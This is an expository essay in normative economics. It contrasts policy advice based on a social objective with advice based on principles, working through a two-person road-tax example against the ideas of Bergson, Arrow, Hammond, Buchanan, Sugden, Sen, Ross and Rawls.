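# The right and the good in normative economics: policy advice from a social objective and policy advice from principles

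## What are a social objective, the right and the good?

Normative economics studies which policies are better than others and which ones a government ought to adopt. Most economists who give such advice start from a social objective, a ranking of policies or outcomes, and recommend whatever ranks highest. Baujard (2022), in *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, describes the standard procedure, in which the evaluator should recommend policy A over policy B if A has better consequences for social welfare. On another view, advice should apply principles about rights, fairness or procedure, which need not be derived from an objective.

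Suppose a society has two people, with incomes of 20 and 80. The government must raise 10 to repair a road that both of them use, and it asks for advice on two taxes. A "top tax" would take all 10 from the richer person, leaving incomes of 20 and 70. A "head tax" would take 5 from each, leaving 15 and 75. One adviser puts each pair of incomes into a formula and recommends the tax with the higher score. Another adviser asks whether either tax wrongs anyone, for example whether the richer person has a claim to keep what they earned, or whether it is fair for one person to pay for a road that both use. This second adviser may have no opinion about which pair of incomes is better overall.

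### The good and the right

The scoring adviser starts from the good, which is what makes one state of affairs better or worse than another. The other adviser asks about the right, which is what one ought to do or may do. The economist Itai Sher makes the same distinction in a paper on tax policy, *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021).

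The British philosopher W. D. Ross used the two terms as the title of *The Right and the Good* (1930). Crisp's *The Right and the Morally Good* reprints the first chapter with a commentary. The chapter mostly distinguishes "right" from "morally good". Ross considers a man who pays a debt only because he fears the legal consequences of not paying. Some people would deny that he did what was right, since an act done from fear has no moral value. Ross thinks many of them are confusing rightness with moral goodness. Calling an act right means that it ought to be done, whereas its moral goodness depends on the motive. A legislature that adopts a fair tax only to win votes can, in this sense, do the right thing.

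Ross adds that a person sometimes ought to do one of several acts but has no duty to choose any particular one. Each of the acts is then right, but none of them is the person's duty. If neither road tax wrongs anyone, the adviser who asks about wrongs can report that the government may adopt either. The scoring adviser can say the same only when the two scores tie.

Rawls (1971), in *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice*, called the right and the good the two main concepts of ethics and held that the structure of an ethical theory depends largely on how it connects them. Teleological theories connect them in the simplest way. They define the good independently of the right, then define an act or institution as right if it maximises the good, that is, if it produces at least as much good as any available alternative.

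For Rawls, a theory that maximises something is teleological only if it defines the good "without reference to the right". A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only good, can do this by ranking pleasures before settling what anyone ought to do. Rawls held that someone who counts a good distribution among the goods to be maximised no longer has a teleological view in the classical sense, because how to distribute things is intuitively a question of right. If the scoring adviser gives the top tax extra points for fairness, the score already contains a judgement about the right.

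### Consequentialism, welfarism and utilitarianism

The more common term today is consequentialism, the view that the right act or policy is the one with the best consequences. Some philosophers use the word more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* applies the word to any theory on which rightness depends only on consequences, including the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas.

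A consequentialist still has to say what makes consequences good. One answer is welfarism, the view that the goodness of a state depends only on individuals' welfare, which economists usually call utility when they write it as a number. Baujard credits the economist Amartya Sen with introducing the concept in the late 1970s, and notes that for a welfarist, rights and freedom can matter only through their effects on well-being.

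Utilitarianism is narrower again. In a lecture from the same period, Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, treats it as a special case of welfarism, the case in which the goodness of a state is the sum of the utilities in it. A different welfarist might look only at the utility of the worst-off person. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, takes the old-fashioned doctrine apart into four principles:

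- **Consequentialism:** one should do the available act that has the best consequences.
- **Personal good:** a state of affairs is good only so far as it is good for people.
- **Additivity:** to find how good it is for people, one adds up each person's wellbeing.
- **Hedonism:** a person's wellbeing is the preponderance of pleasure over pain in their life.

Few modern authors accept all four without reservation. Baujard notes that most cost–benefit analysts measure well-being by what people would pay for a thing, not by pleasure. Economists also tend to limit the scope of the first principle. Broome mentions James Mirrlees's work on income tax, which uses utilitarianism to design the tax system. Used as a public morality in this way, utilitarianism applies to governments and institutions but not to private conduct.

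A consequentialist need not be a welfarist. For example, someone might think that the best state of affairs is the one with the fewest violations of certain rights, and that governments should bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the name "utilitarianism of rights" for such theories. They are consequentialist because they derive the right from a ranking of states of affairs, but they are not welfarist, because two states can give everyone the same welfare and still differ in how many rights someone has violated. An adviser with this view would recommend one wrongful seizure of property if it prevented two others. An adviser who treats property rights as side constraints would not, because side constraints are limits that hold even when breaking them would lead to fewer breaches overall.

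### Rankings and social welfare functions

To recommend the best policy, an adviser needs a ranking with a highest-ranked option. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives the standard definitions. *xRy* means "x is at least as good as y". The relation *R* is transitive if *xRy* and *yRz* imply *xRz*. It is complete if, for any two distinct options, *xRy* or *yRx* or both. If both hold, the options are equally good, and if only *xRy* holds, x is better.

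Majority voting can violate transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with a case that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Three people vote on three options. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference forms a cycle even though each voter's ranking is transitive. No option is best, since for each one there is another that a majority prefers.

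A social welfare function avoids the problem by construction. It is a social objective written as a function, usually of the utilities of all individuals: W(u₁, u₂) in the two-person case. Each state gets a single number, and since numbers themselves come in a complete and transitive order, so do the states. (Kenneth Arrow, whose theorem concerns collective choice, used the same name for something else, a rule that turns any list of individual rankings into a social ranking.)

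### Scoring the two taxes

The utilitarian social welfare function is the sum W = u₁ + u₂. In the standard theory of optimal taxation, as Sher describes it, the economist maximises this sum over the whole population, subject to the tax raising enough revenue.

The scoring adviser also has to know how income turns into utility. Suppose, for simplicity, that each person's utility is the square root of their income. Incomes of 20 and 80 then give utilities of 4.47 and 8.94, or 13.42 in total. The total falls to 12.84 under the top tax and 12.53 under the head tax. The road is the same in either case, so the adviser compares only these totals and recommends the top tax.

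Marginal utility, the extra utility a person would get from one more unit of income, explains the result. With a square-root curve, marginal utility at income c is 1/(2√c), which is 0.112 at an income of 20 and 0.056 at an income of 80. An extra dollar therefore gives the poorer person twice as much utility. Moving a dollar from the richer person to the poorer raises the sum of utilities, and each further transfer raises it by less until both incomes reach 50, where the marginal utilities are equal and the sum is at its maximum of 14.14.

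Broome points out that this reasoning needs more than diminishing marginal utility, which concerns what extra income does for a single person and by itself implies nothing about two different people. The calculation also assumed that income benefits both people alike, which Broome calls plainly false as a general claim. Sen's example is a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. If the disabled person has an income of 20 and the pleasure-wizard has 80, with utilities of ½√20 and √80, their marginal utilities are both 0.056, and this split of a total income of 100 maximizes the utilitarian sum. An extra dollar adds more to the utilitarian sum when it goes to the poorer person if and only if that person's marginal utility is higher.

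Some welfare economists prefer a function that gives extra weight to the badly off directly. In Broome's notation, this function is W = f(u₁) + f(u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the two people's wellbeing. The function f is strictly concave, so each further unit of a person's wellbeing adds less to W. Philosophers often call this the priority view, and Blackorby and Bossert classify such sums of transformed utilities as generalized utilitarianism. If f is the natural logarithm and utility is again the square root of income for both people, a dollar at an income of 20 counts four times as much as a dollar at 80, compared with twice as much under the plain sum.

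Both functions rank the top tax above the head tax. Their rankings differ when redistribution is wasteful, for example when a transfer takes 16 from the richer person but only 8 reaches the poorer one and the rest is spent on administration.

| Policy | Incomes | Plain sum | Concave sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 20 and 80 | 13.42 | 3.69 |
| Top tax | 20 and 70 | 12.84 | 3.62 |
| Head tax | 15 and 75 | 12.53 | 3.51 |
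| Wasteful transfer | 28 and 64 | 13.29 | 3.75 |

Compared with no tax, the transfer lowers the plain sum and raises the concave one. Half of every dollar is lost in the transfer. Under the plain sum, a dollar is worth at most twice as much to the recipient as to the taxpayer, so the recipient's gain cannot exceed the taxpayer's loss. Under the concave sum the ratio is four, so the gain can exceed the loss, at least at first.

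The concave sum is a little hard to place in Rawls's classification. Broome observes that it is not strictly egalitarian, since what one person's wellbeing adds to the score does not depend on how anyone else is doing. It includes no separate good of equality, so perhaps it is still teleological in the classical sense. But somebody has to choose how sharply f bends, and it is hard to see how they could do that without considering what the worse off are owed.

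### The Pareto principle

The Pareto principle is a widely accepted condition on social objectives that requires no choice of f and no comparison of one person's utility with another's. Under one form, weak Pareto, an option is socially better than another if everyone prefers it. Under another, Pareto indifference, two options are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them. Blackorby and Bossert state both in terms of utility, with "better off" and "equally well off" in place of preference and indifference.

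Weak Pareto alone leaves many policies unranked. Suppose the government can shorten a tax form so that it takes both people an hour to fill in instead of a day, and nothing else changes. Both will prefer the shorter form, so the change is an improvement. But weak Pareto does not rank the top tax against the head tax, because the poorer person does better under the first and the richer person under the second. A ranking built only from unanimous preferences is transitive but far from complete.

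Pareto indifference has a large consequence, although it looks like the more modest condition. Suppose the government could collect the head tax in two ways, one of which breaks a promise, and each person would be equally well off either way. Pareto indifference implies that the two ways are equally good, despite the broken promise. Blackorby and Bossert accordingly say that welfarism rests mainly on this condition.

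### Three questions about advice

The two advisers might both recommend the top tax and still disagree about whether an economist needs a social objective to give advice or only a set of principles. Sher allows for advice from principles. Whether principles are enough depends largely on whether the right is separate from maximising the good. If it is, a government could know which outcome is best and still not know what it ought to do.

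Another method seems to avoid the choice. An economist can examine small changes to the current tax without stating an objective for society as a whole, and multiply each person's gains and losses by a welfare weight, a number that may reflect any moral consideration. This method has only a local objective, a criterion for small steps. A global ranking would also have to compare policies that are far apart, and it would have to be transitive. If no global ranking agrees with all the small steps, it is unclear how much the advice is worth.

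## Does policy advice need a social objective?

The scoring adviser recommended the top tax because a formula gave it the higher score. Somebody had to choose that formula, and in the 1930s many economists doubted that they should be the ones to choose it. Bromley (1989), in *The Poverty of Efficiency*, traces the doubt to Lionel Robbins, a London economist who argued in 1932 that economics studies means and must take ends as given. On this view, an economist could not say, as a scientist, that the richer road user would miss a dollar less than the poorer one.

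In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that seemed to avoid the banned comparison of one person's utility with another's. A change passes if the gainers could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay anything. But Tibor Scitovsky soon showed that after the government makes a change that passes the test, reversing it can pass too.

### Stating the values openly

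Abram Bergson had already taken a more direct course in *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1938). He set out to state precisely the value judgements economists rely on when they draw conclusions about maximum welfare, and he wrote them into what economists now call a social welfare function. Paul Samuelson developed the idea in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). Samuelson allowed the values to be anyone's, including those of a benevolent despot, a complete egotist or God. He required only that they rank any two states of the economy, with ties allowed, and that the ranking be transitive. The economist works out which policy is best according to those values and need not share them.

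The method is attractive because a reader who dislikes a recommendation can find the assumption responsible for it. Climate policy offers a current example of how much can depend on such an assumption. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang 2026) compares two sets of welfare weights in RICE, a regional model of the climate and the world economy. The model maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Its usual weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, are inversely proportional to marginal utility, so they are higher for richer regions. In the road example, where the poorer person's marginal utility is twice the richer person's, Negishi weights would count the richer person's utility twice as heavily. The two differences cancel, so a dollar counts the same whoever receives it. Utilitarian weights count everyone's utility equally, so a dollar counts for more in a poor region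 than in a rich one.

Lang assumes that countries make no transfers to each other. If there is a single global carbon price, utilitarian weights raise the optimal price in 2025 by about 15%. If prices can differ by region, they are higher in rich regions and lower in poor ones, and cumulative global emissions are 21% lower than in the Negishi solution.

Lang shows that in theory extra concern for the poor can either raise or lower the optimal price, because cutting emissions costs poor countries money too. The direction depends on who bears the damage from climate change and who bears the cost of preventing it. In the simulations with a uniform price, the price rises mainly because of Africa, which has the highest marginal damages and the fastest population growth. The best uniform price for Africa is more than twice the best one for the United States.

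Negishi weights began as a device for computing a market equilibrium. Modellers also adopted them to stop their models from recommending large transfers between regions, which they considered politically unrealistic. Someone who only wants to simulate markets can perhaps use the weights without taking a moral position, although Lang notes that critics doubt even this. But a government that treats the resulting price as a recommendation is taking a moral position. Lang finds that, under certain assumptions, Negishi weights work like a vote in which every dollar counts once, while utilitarian weights work roughly like a vote in which every person counts once. Bergson's method makes the government's choice between these weights hard to overlook, but cannot settle it.

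### Transitive and Paretian rankings

An adviser could state values openly in prose, without a social welfare function. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2018) give a stronger argument for the function in *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness*. They say that Bergson and Samuelson introduced it because nothing else can yield a social ranking that is transitive and respects the Pareto principle.

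This follows if "Paretian" includes Pareto indifference. Suppose each person has the same utility under policy x as under policy x′. By Pareto indifference, the two policies are equally good. If x is better than a third policy y, then by transitivity x′ is also better than y. A policy's rank therefore depends only on the utilities it produces, so a ranking of policies amounts to a ranking of lists of utilities. A function such as W(u₁, u₂) is the obvious way to write down such a ranking.

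A social ranking cannot always be represented by a numerical objective. For example, a ranking for two people might compare the worse-off person's utility first and use the other person's utility only to break ties. This ranking is transitive and Paretian, but no function can assign scores in the right order. Each utility level of the worse-off person would need its own interval of scores, because the better-off person's utility can vary while that level stays fixed. There are uncountably many such levels, and the number line cannot contain uncountably many non-overlapping intervals.

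Fleurbaey and Maniquet acknowledge in a footnote that their claim is formally true only if one strengthens transitivity into representability by a function. They add that they mean the "social welfare function approach" to include transitive Paretian rankings that no function represents. That makes the claim close to true by definition, but the argument about x and x′ still holds. An adviser who thinks a broken promise makes a policy worse, even when it leaves everyone's utility unchanged, has to give up either transitivity or Pareto indifference. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell had already proved a more general version of this conflict in 2001.

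Fleurbaey and Maniquet also have a practical reason for wanting a ranking that covers distant policies, since many tax reforms are not small. Their own method includes fairness in its measure of each person's well-being and then ranks policies in the usual way.

### Arrow and the order of voting

None of this explains why a social ranking has to be transitive. Kenneth Arrow made transitivity part of what economists call collective rationality, the condition that the rule for combining individual rankings should produce a complete and transitive social ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow (1950) points out that legislatures usually choose among several alternatives through a series of votes on pairs. His example is the United States Congress, which had recently considered three options for federal aid to state education: none,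 aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

Suppose the majorities form a cycle like Condorcet's. One majority prefers no aid to aid for only public schools, another prefers aid for only public schools to aid for both, and a third prefers aid for both to no aid. If Congress first votes between no aid and aid for only public schools, no aid wins and then loses to aid for both. If it first votes between the two kinds of aid, aid for only public schools wins and then loses to no aid. Whichever option enters last is adopted, so the person who sets the agenda can decide the result. In the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1963), Arrow's basic reason for collective rationality was that the final choice should not depend on the path to it.

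The requirement that a procedure reach the same result by every path justifies slightly less than a complete and transitive ranking. Charles Plott showed in 1973 that a procedure can meet this requirement without such a ranking. An argument for a full ranking needs stronger premises, and Peter Hammond has supplied some.

### Hammond's decision trees

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, does not assume that an ethical theory contains a ranking. He starts with decision trees, diagrams in which some branching points are choices, others are chance events with known probabilities, and every path ends in a consequence. An ethical theory has to include a behaviour norm, which specifies one or more acceptable moves at every point of choice. Hammond places three conditions on the norm:

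- **Unrestricted domain:** it applies to every logically possible finite tree whose endpoints are consequences of the relevant kind.
- **Consistency:** what it prescribes at a given point is the same whether one looks at the whole tree or only at the part that still lies ahead.
- **Consequentialism:** if two trees make the same consequences available, following the norm leads to the same set of consequences in both, however the trees arrange the choices.

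A small case shows how these conditions exclude cycles. Suppose that, in choices between two taxes, the norm prescribes the top tax over the head tax, the head tax over a fuel tax, and the fuel tax over the top tax. When a council chooses among all three at once, the norm has to permit at least one of them, say the top tax. Now suppose the council first decides whether to adopt the head tax and, if it doesn't, then chooses between the top tax and the fuel tax. The norm prescribes the fuel tax at the second step, so the council can never reach the top tax by following the norm. This violates the consequentialist condition, because the same three taxes were available in the one-step choice and the norm permitted the top tax there. The condition is also violated if the norm permits one of the other taxes, because for each tax there is another that the norm prescribes over it.

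Together, the three conditions imply that the norm always picks the highest-ranked of the available consequences according to some complete and transitive ranking. Because the trees can include chance, the conditions also imply the independence condition of expected utility theory, on which mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportions leaves their order unchanged. They do not guarantee that a utility function represents the ranking. In Hammond's counterexample, which has three possible outcomes, the ranking always favours a higher probability of the first outcome and uses the probability of the second only to break ties. This ranking satisfies all three conditions, yet no utility function represents it. To guarantee a utility function, Hammond adds a continuity condition, so that prescriptions do not jump when probabilities change slightly. Further conditions about individuals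 make the function a sum of individual welfares, much like the classical utilitarian's.

Some people object that ethics is too subtle to reduce to maximising a ranking. Hammond replies that a ranking can be a simple concept even if the things it ranks are immensely complicated. In chess, for example, each player has an optimal strategy, but nobody can find it.

To reject the conclusion, a critic has to reject a premise, and the consequentialist condition is the natural choice. A council might adopt the head tax after hearing both residents or after locking the poorer one out of the meeting. Incomes end up the same either way, but on many views the council acts wrongly in the second case because of how it reached its decision.

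Hammond answers by describing consequences more fully. If it matters that the council excluded someone, "the head tax, after excluding a resident" is a different consequence from "the head tax, after a hearing". Sen had accepted that a broad description of consequences is helpful, even essential, but thought that evaluating consequences would still differ from judging acts in a way that is merely sensitive to them. Hammond denies this, because any other consideration that matters can also be included in the description. He admits that this makes consequentialism a tautology. It gains content only once someone has said which consequences count, and he would rather people argued about that.

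Fuller descriptions of consequences make the unrestricted domain harder to defend. Suppose a critic objects to imposing the head tax when a fairer tax is available, and Hammond accordingly counts "the head tax, imposed although a fairer tax was available" as a consequence. The unrestricted domain then includes a tree with this consequence at its only endpoint. But no fairer tax was available in that tree, so the description is false. Hammond wants a complete theory to handle even entirely hypothetical problems, but this one seems to be impossible, not just hypothetical. The critic can therefore refuse the consequentialist condition if the descriptions are thin, or the unrestricted domain if they are full. Hammond validly derives a ranking from his conditions, but his result does not show that an adviser who cares about procedure has made a mistake.

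### Advice about other people's ends

Suppose the council says it wants 10 for the road and will not tax anyone with an income below 30. An economist can answer that the top tax would meet both conditions and the head tax would not, without saying whether either tax is a good idea. The advice is conditional on ends the client has chosen.

Hausman and McPherson (2006), in *How Could Ethics Matter to Economics?*, describe the view of economists as engineers. A civil engineer can tell a government how much electricity a dam would generate and how much land it would flood, but someone else decides whether to build it. They set out the reasoning as a syllogism: policy ought to achieve a certain goal within certain constraints, policy X does so, therefore the government should adopt X. This is too simple, because X may also have bad effects and a better policy may also meet the goal. The obvious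 repair is to start from a complete moral ranking of consequences, but then the adviser again needs a social objective, though the client now supplies it.

No client has a social objective to give an adviser. Hausman and McPherson observe that no existing moral system is refined enough to give a complete ranking, and that economists could not predict all the relevant consequences anyway. They follow Fritz Machlup, who noted that politics rarely produces a clear statement of its economic problems. When Bulgaria and Latvia were turning command economies into market economies, their governments could hardly have given foreign advisers a full list of goals with precise weights. An adviser in that position has to work out what the government and the public care about, and will probably fill some of the gaps with their own values.

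Ends and means are also harder to separate than they seem. Bromley doubts that any policy is a neutral means, without value or disvalue of its own. The two road taxes raise the same 10, but the residents may care a great deal about which one the council uses.

Some economists have tried to avoid the problem by advising only on efficiency. Arnold Harberger, in a 1971 article that Bromley quotes, compared economists to highway engineers, who have professional standards for the thickness of the road base but none for scenic beauty. He thought economists similarly had no professional standards for the distribution of income. Bromley objects that efficiency cannot be separated from distribution. The value of what an economy produces is measured by weighting goods by their prices, which depend on who has the money to buy things. If the poorer road user had a larger share of the income, the same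 goods might have a different total value.

A deeper objection is that choosing a client is also a value judgement. An economist who helps a ministry tax its poorest citizens efficiently has chosen to serve the ministry and not the citizens. A defender can reply that this is a judgement about whom to work for, like the ones lawyers make, and that the advice itself remains conditional. That is a fair reply, since the statement "if you want 10 from these people, this is the cheapest way to get it" may be true whoever makes it. But the economist still needs a reason to help, and the client's request is a weak one when the client's aims are bad.

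### Buchanan's test of agreement

The economist James Buchanan thought that the search for a social objective rested on a mistake about what a society is. In a 1954 article, *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, he wrote that voting and the market both come from a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility" (quoted by his colleague Donald Boudreaux in *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). In his view, only individuals have preferences and make choices, so he saw no reason to expect a society's decisions to be consistent in the way a person's are expected to be.

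He and Gordon Tullock expanded on this in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Group decisions, they say, are the results of combining people's separate choices under an agreed set of rules. They see no reason to expect these results to be orderly, or to think it desirable that they should be. They name Arrow as seeming to assume otherwise. In the 1954 article, Buchanan had also seen an advantage in majorities that shift from one vote to the next, since no single majority can then impose its will permanently.

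This seems to leave an economist with nothing to recommend. Buchanan answered in *Positive Economics, Welfare Economics, and Political Economy* (1959). According to a summary by Students For Liberty (2024), a libertarian organisation, the economist should look for changes that everyone affected would accept, with full compensation for anyone the change would otherwise harm. The proposal is a hypothesis, tested by whether people agree to it unanimously or nearly so. Kaldor and Hicks had asked only whether the gainers could compensate the losers, but Buchanan wanted the compensation to be part of the proposal, because "only through the compensation device can appropriate criteria for 'improvement' be discovered".

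Suppose the road costs 10 and an economist guesses that it is worth 12 to the richer person and 4 to the poorer one. The head tax, at 5 each, would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, since the richer person gains 7 and the poorer loses only 1. It would fail Buchanan's test, because the poorer person would vote against it. So the economist might propose that the richer person pay 7 and the poorer 3. If both accept, the guess was good enough, and if either refuses, the economist tries another proposal.

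In a reminiscence quoted by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2003), Buchanan credits the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell with the idea that economists should stop advising governments as if governments were benevolent despots. He also says that he rejected efficiency as an independent standard very early on. Geoffrey Brennan, in an article for the Centre for Independent Studies (2015), contrasts Samuelson's view that a government could in principle impose an efficient allocation with Buchanan's view that efficiency emerges, if at all, from people making exchanges under suitable institutions.

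The weakness of Buchanan's test is how it treats people who start with little. If the road is worth only 8 to the richer person, the top tax fails the test, and the poorer person has to contribute at least 2. This holds however the two got their incomes. A plain transfer from rich to poor would normally fail too, since the rich person can veto it. Arrow had already objected to confining policy to changes that injure nobody, because he saw no reason to do so unless one thinks the status quo has some ethical authority. He added that, even when everyone can gain, there are usually many ways to share the gain, and society needs a criterion for choosing among them. In the first version of the road case, the residents could split the cost 7 and 3, or 8 and 2, or in the proportions of the top tax, and each split would leave both of them better off than no road.

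In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan replied that the status quo has no special merit and is just where any change has to start. But every method of advice starts from the status quo. The scoring adviser also starts from incomes of 20 and 80, but can recommend taking from one person to give to the other. A unanimity rule, by contrast, gives anyone who benefits from the status quo the power to keep it.

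A refusal is also poor evidence about what people value, because someone who would gain 1 from a proposal may still vote against it in the hope of a better offer. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock treat the cost of reaching decisions as a separate consideration, to be weighed against the harm that collective action can prevent. Econlib's biography of Buchanan reports that he and Tullock found strict unanimity unworkable in practice and considered modified versions, which they called "workable unanimity".

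Buchanan's more lasting response was to separate two levels of choice. People first choose a constitution, or the rules of the game, and then make ordinary decisions under it. Agreement is easier at the first level because people do not know which side of later disputes they will be on. A young worker who does not know whether they will ever have a high income might accept a rule that taxes high incomes. Buchanan urged economists to give more of their advice at this level. Advice at this level helps with the veto, but only to the extent that people are uncertain about their prospects. Someone who already owns a great deal of land can predict fairly well how a land tax would affect them.

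### Sugden's advice to citizens

The British economist Robert Sugden shares Buchanan's suspicion of despots, but in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) he addresses economic advice to individual citizens who might make mutually beneficial agreements with each other. In *Can Normative Economics Be Convincing Without the Notion of Well-Being?*, Kwarciński and Turek (2021) identify two reasons why Sugden rejects the usual picture, in which an economist advises a planner on how to increase welfare.

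One argument against a social objective comes from behavioural economics. Economists usually measure a person's welfare by how far they get what they prefer, which works only if their preferences are stable and consistent. Experiments suggest that people's preferences often are not. A cafeteria customer, for example, may choose cake or fruit depending on which is in front. Some economists respond by trying to work out what the customer would choose with better reasoning, and then arranging the counter to encourage that choice. Sugden concludes that economics should give up maximising welfare and continue to respect what people choose.

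His other reason is that advice to citizens has to convince them by appealing to something they want. A planner may like the idea of correcting people's mistakes, but the citizens whose judgement the planner overrides have no particular reason to accept it.

Sugden replaces welfare with opportunity. He counts people as well-off if they can choose anything they might want and would pay for. The cafeteria customer may have no settled preference between cake and fruit, but still has reason to want both on the counter. Since most things people want come from other people, he extends the criterion to groups, whose members should be able to make any feasible transaction among themselves that they are all willing to make. Sugden defends competitive markets on this ground. An economist who advised the two road users in this spirit would describe to them a way of sharing the cost that each could willingly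 accept, rather than tell the council which tax was better.

Kwarciński and Turek argue that Sugden has modified the concept of well-being more than he has replaced it. His criterion is still a test of whether a person is well off, based on what the person can get. A planner could presumably measure everyone's opportunities and try to maximise the total. Sugden would not address such a planner, but that is his choice of audience, which the criterion does not require.

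A more serious difficulty for tax policy is that what people can choose depends on what they can pay. Mutually beneficial trades start from what each side already has. The criterion therefore explains well why two people should be free to trade, but it offers much less guidance on how much each should have to trade with, which is what a large part of tax policy is about.

### Sen's incomplete rankings

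Amartya Sen accepts that advice involves ranking policies but does not require the ranking to be complete. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009) he argues that people can recognise and remove particular injustices without first agreeing on what a perfectly just society would be. Knowing that the Mona Lisa is the best picture in the world does not help someone decide whether a Picasso is better than a Dalí. Several reasonable principles may also survive scrutiny and agree about some pairs of options but not others.

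Suppose an adviser finds both the plain sum and the concave sum reasonable and has no way to decide between them. The adviser will call one tax better than another only if both sums rank it higher. For a fair comparison, every policy in the table below pays for the road. The "top tax with transfer" takes a further 16 from the richer person, of which 8 reaches the poorer one. The "costly top tax" is the ordinary top tax with an extra 1 lost in administration.

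| Policy | Incomes | Plain sum | Concave sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tax | 20 and 70 | 12.84 | 3.62 |
| Top tax with transfer | 28 and 54 | 12.64 | 3.66 |
| Costly top tax | 20 and 69 | 12.78 | 3.61 |
| Head tax | 15 and 75 | 12.53 | 3.51 |

Both sums rank the head tax last and the top tax above its costly version, but they place the transfer differently. The adviser can therefore tell the council to reject the head tax and the costly top tax, but has to leave the transfer and the original top tax unranked.

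In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no available option is better. Here the top tax and the top tax with transfer are both maximal, but neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. Sen thinks it reasonable to choose either. Hausman and McPherson similarly say that actual governments rely on partial moral rankings of the features that stand out.

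Hammond asks why anyone should want a complete ranking rather than an incomplete one, and his trees contain an answer. Suppose the council first decides whether to adopt the top tax or drop it for good. If it drops it, it later chooses between the top tax with transfer and the costly top tax. The adviser's ranking allows either, because the costly top tax has the higher plain sum and the top tax with transfer has the higher concave sum. The council can therefore drop the top tax, with the adviser's approval, and end up with the costly version, which leaves the richer person worse off and benefits nobody. The adviser would have ruled that out if the council had faced all the options together.

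This does not happen in every procedure. A legislature that lets the top tax back into a final vote will discard the costly version then, which is why an incomplete ranking can satisfy Plott's requirement even though it violates Hammond's conditions. The problem arises when an early decision is irrevocable, but even then an adviser can avoid the bad result by remembering what the council has turned down and advising against anything worse. Hammond's consistency condition rules out this use of the past unless the history is counted among the consequences. Most people will consider letting the past matter a minor concession if it means they don't have to pretend that one formula is correct.

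### Values, consistency and a maximand

Defenders of a social objective tend to argue for three things at once, and the evidence for them is unequal.

Policy advice needs values, and the alternatives to a social objective rely on them too. Buchanan gives weight to consent, and Sugden to opportunity. An economist who works as an engineer may leave values out of the calculations, but still has to decide which client to serve and how to interpret vague instructions. Bergson was right that it is better to state these values, and the carbon prices show that they can make a considerable difference.

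Advice also needs some consistency. An adviser who prefers the top tax to the head tax, the head tax to a fuel tax and the fuel tax to the top tax will recommend replacing whichever of the three the council adopts. Sher finds such cycles in one method of comparing tax policies. Buchanan denied that a society's decisions have to be consistent, but his own advice would not cycle. If everyone is strictly better off after each change, and each person's preferences are transitive, no series of changes can lead back to the start. The Kaldor-Hicks test does not rule out cycles, because the losers may receive nothing.

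The claim that advice needs a maximand, meaning a single ranking or function to maximise, is much harder to establish. It follows from Hammond's three conditions, but a critic has good reasons to reject at least one of them. Sen's adviser can exclude the head tax without a complete ranking. Buchanan's adviser can propose a division of the cost without ranking the divisions that both people would accept. An adviser who tells the council not to lock a resident out of the meeting may not be ranking outcomes at all.

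## Can the right be separate from maximising the good?

Suppose the richer resident in the road example lent the council some machinery last year, and in return the council promised to split the cost of the next repair equally. The top tax still has the higher score, but the council can keep its promise only by choosing the head tax. Many people would think the promise gives the council a reason to choose the head tax, whether or not that tax does more good.

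### Ross's duties and Rawls's priority of the right

Ross built his theory on such cases. In the second chapter of *The Right and the Good*, he imagined a promise that would produce 1,000 units of good for one person if kept and 1,001 units for someone else if broken, with all other consequences equal in value. If the right act were always the one with the best consequences, the one extra unit would make breaking the promise a duty. Ross thought that only a much larger surplus could justify breaking it.

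Ross concluded that there are several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude, distributing goods justly, helping others and not harming them. He called them prima facie duties because each counts for or against an act but others can outweigh it. A person's actual duty is to do the act with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. Ross therefore still compares options and looks for the best-supported one, but he ranks acts, and the good an act produces is only one of the things that count.

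Ross offered no general rule for the weighing. Rawls thought that a theory with several principles and no order of priority among them was only half a conception of justice. He proposed an order in which basic liberties come first, so a government may not trade them for economic gains. He also explained why the right should limit the pursuit of the good. A person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because the same person gets both. Utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, where one person may bear the loss and another enjoy the gain. Rawls objected that they do not take seriously the distinction between persons.

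For Rawls, the right is prior to the good partly because it determines which satisfactions count. Suppose some residents would enjoy seeing a minority barred from the road. A utilitarian has to count their enjoyment, and can oppose the ban only if other effects outweigh it. Rawls gives that enjoyment no value, because it depends on an injustice. The priority of the right is still compatible with maximising something. Rawls wanted governments to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, but only by means that respect the basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

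### Nozick's side constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick separated the right from the good more sharply than Rawls did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he made respect for individual rights the key standard for judging what a state does, and concluded that only a minimal state is legitimate.

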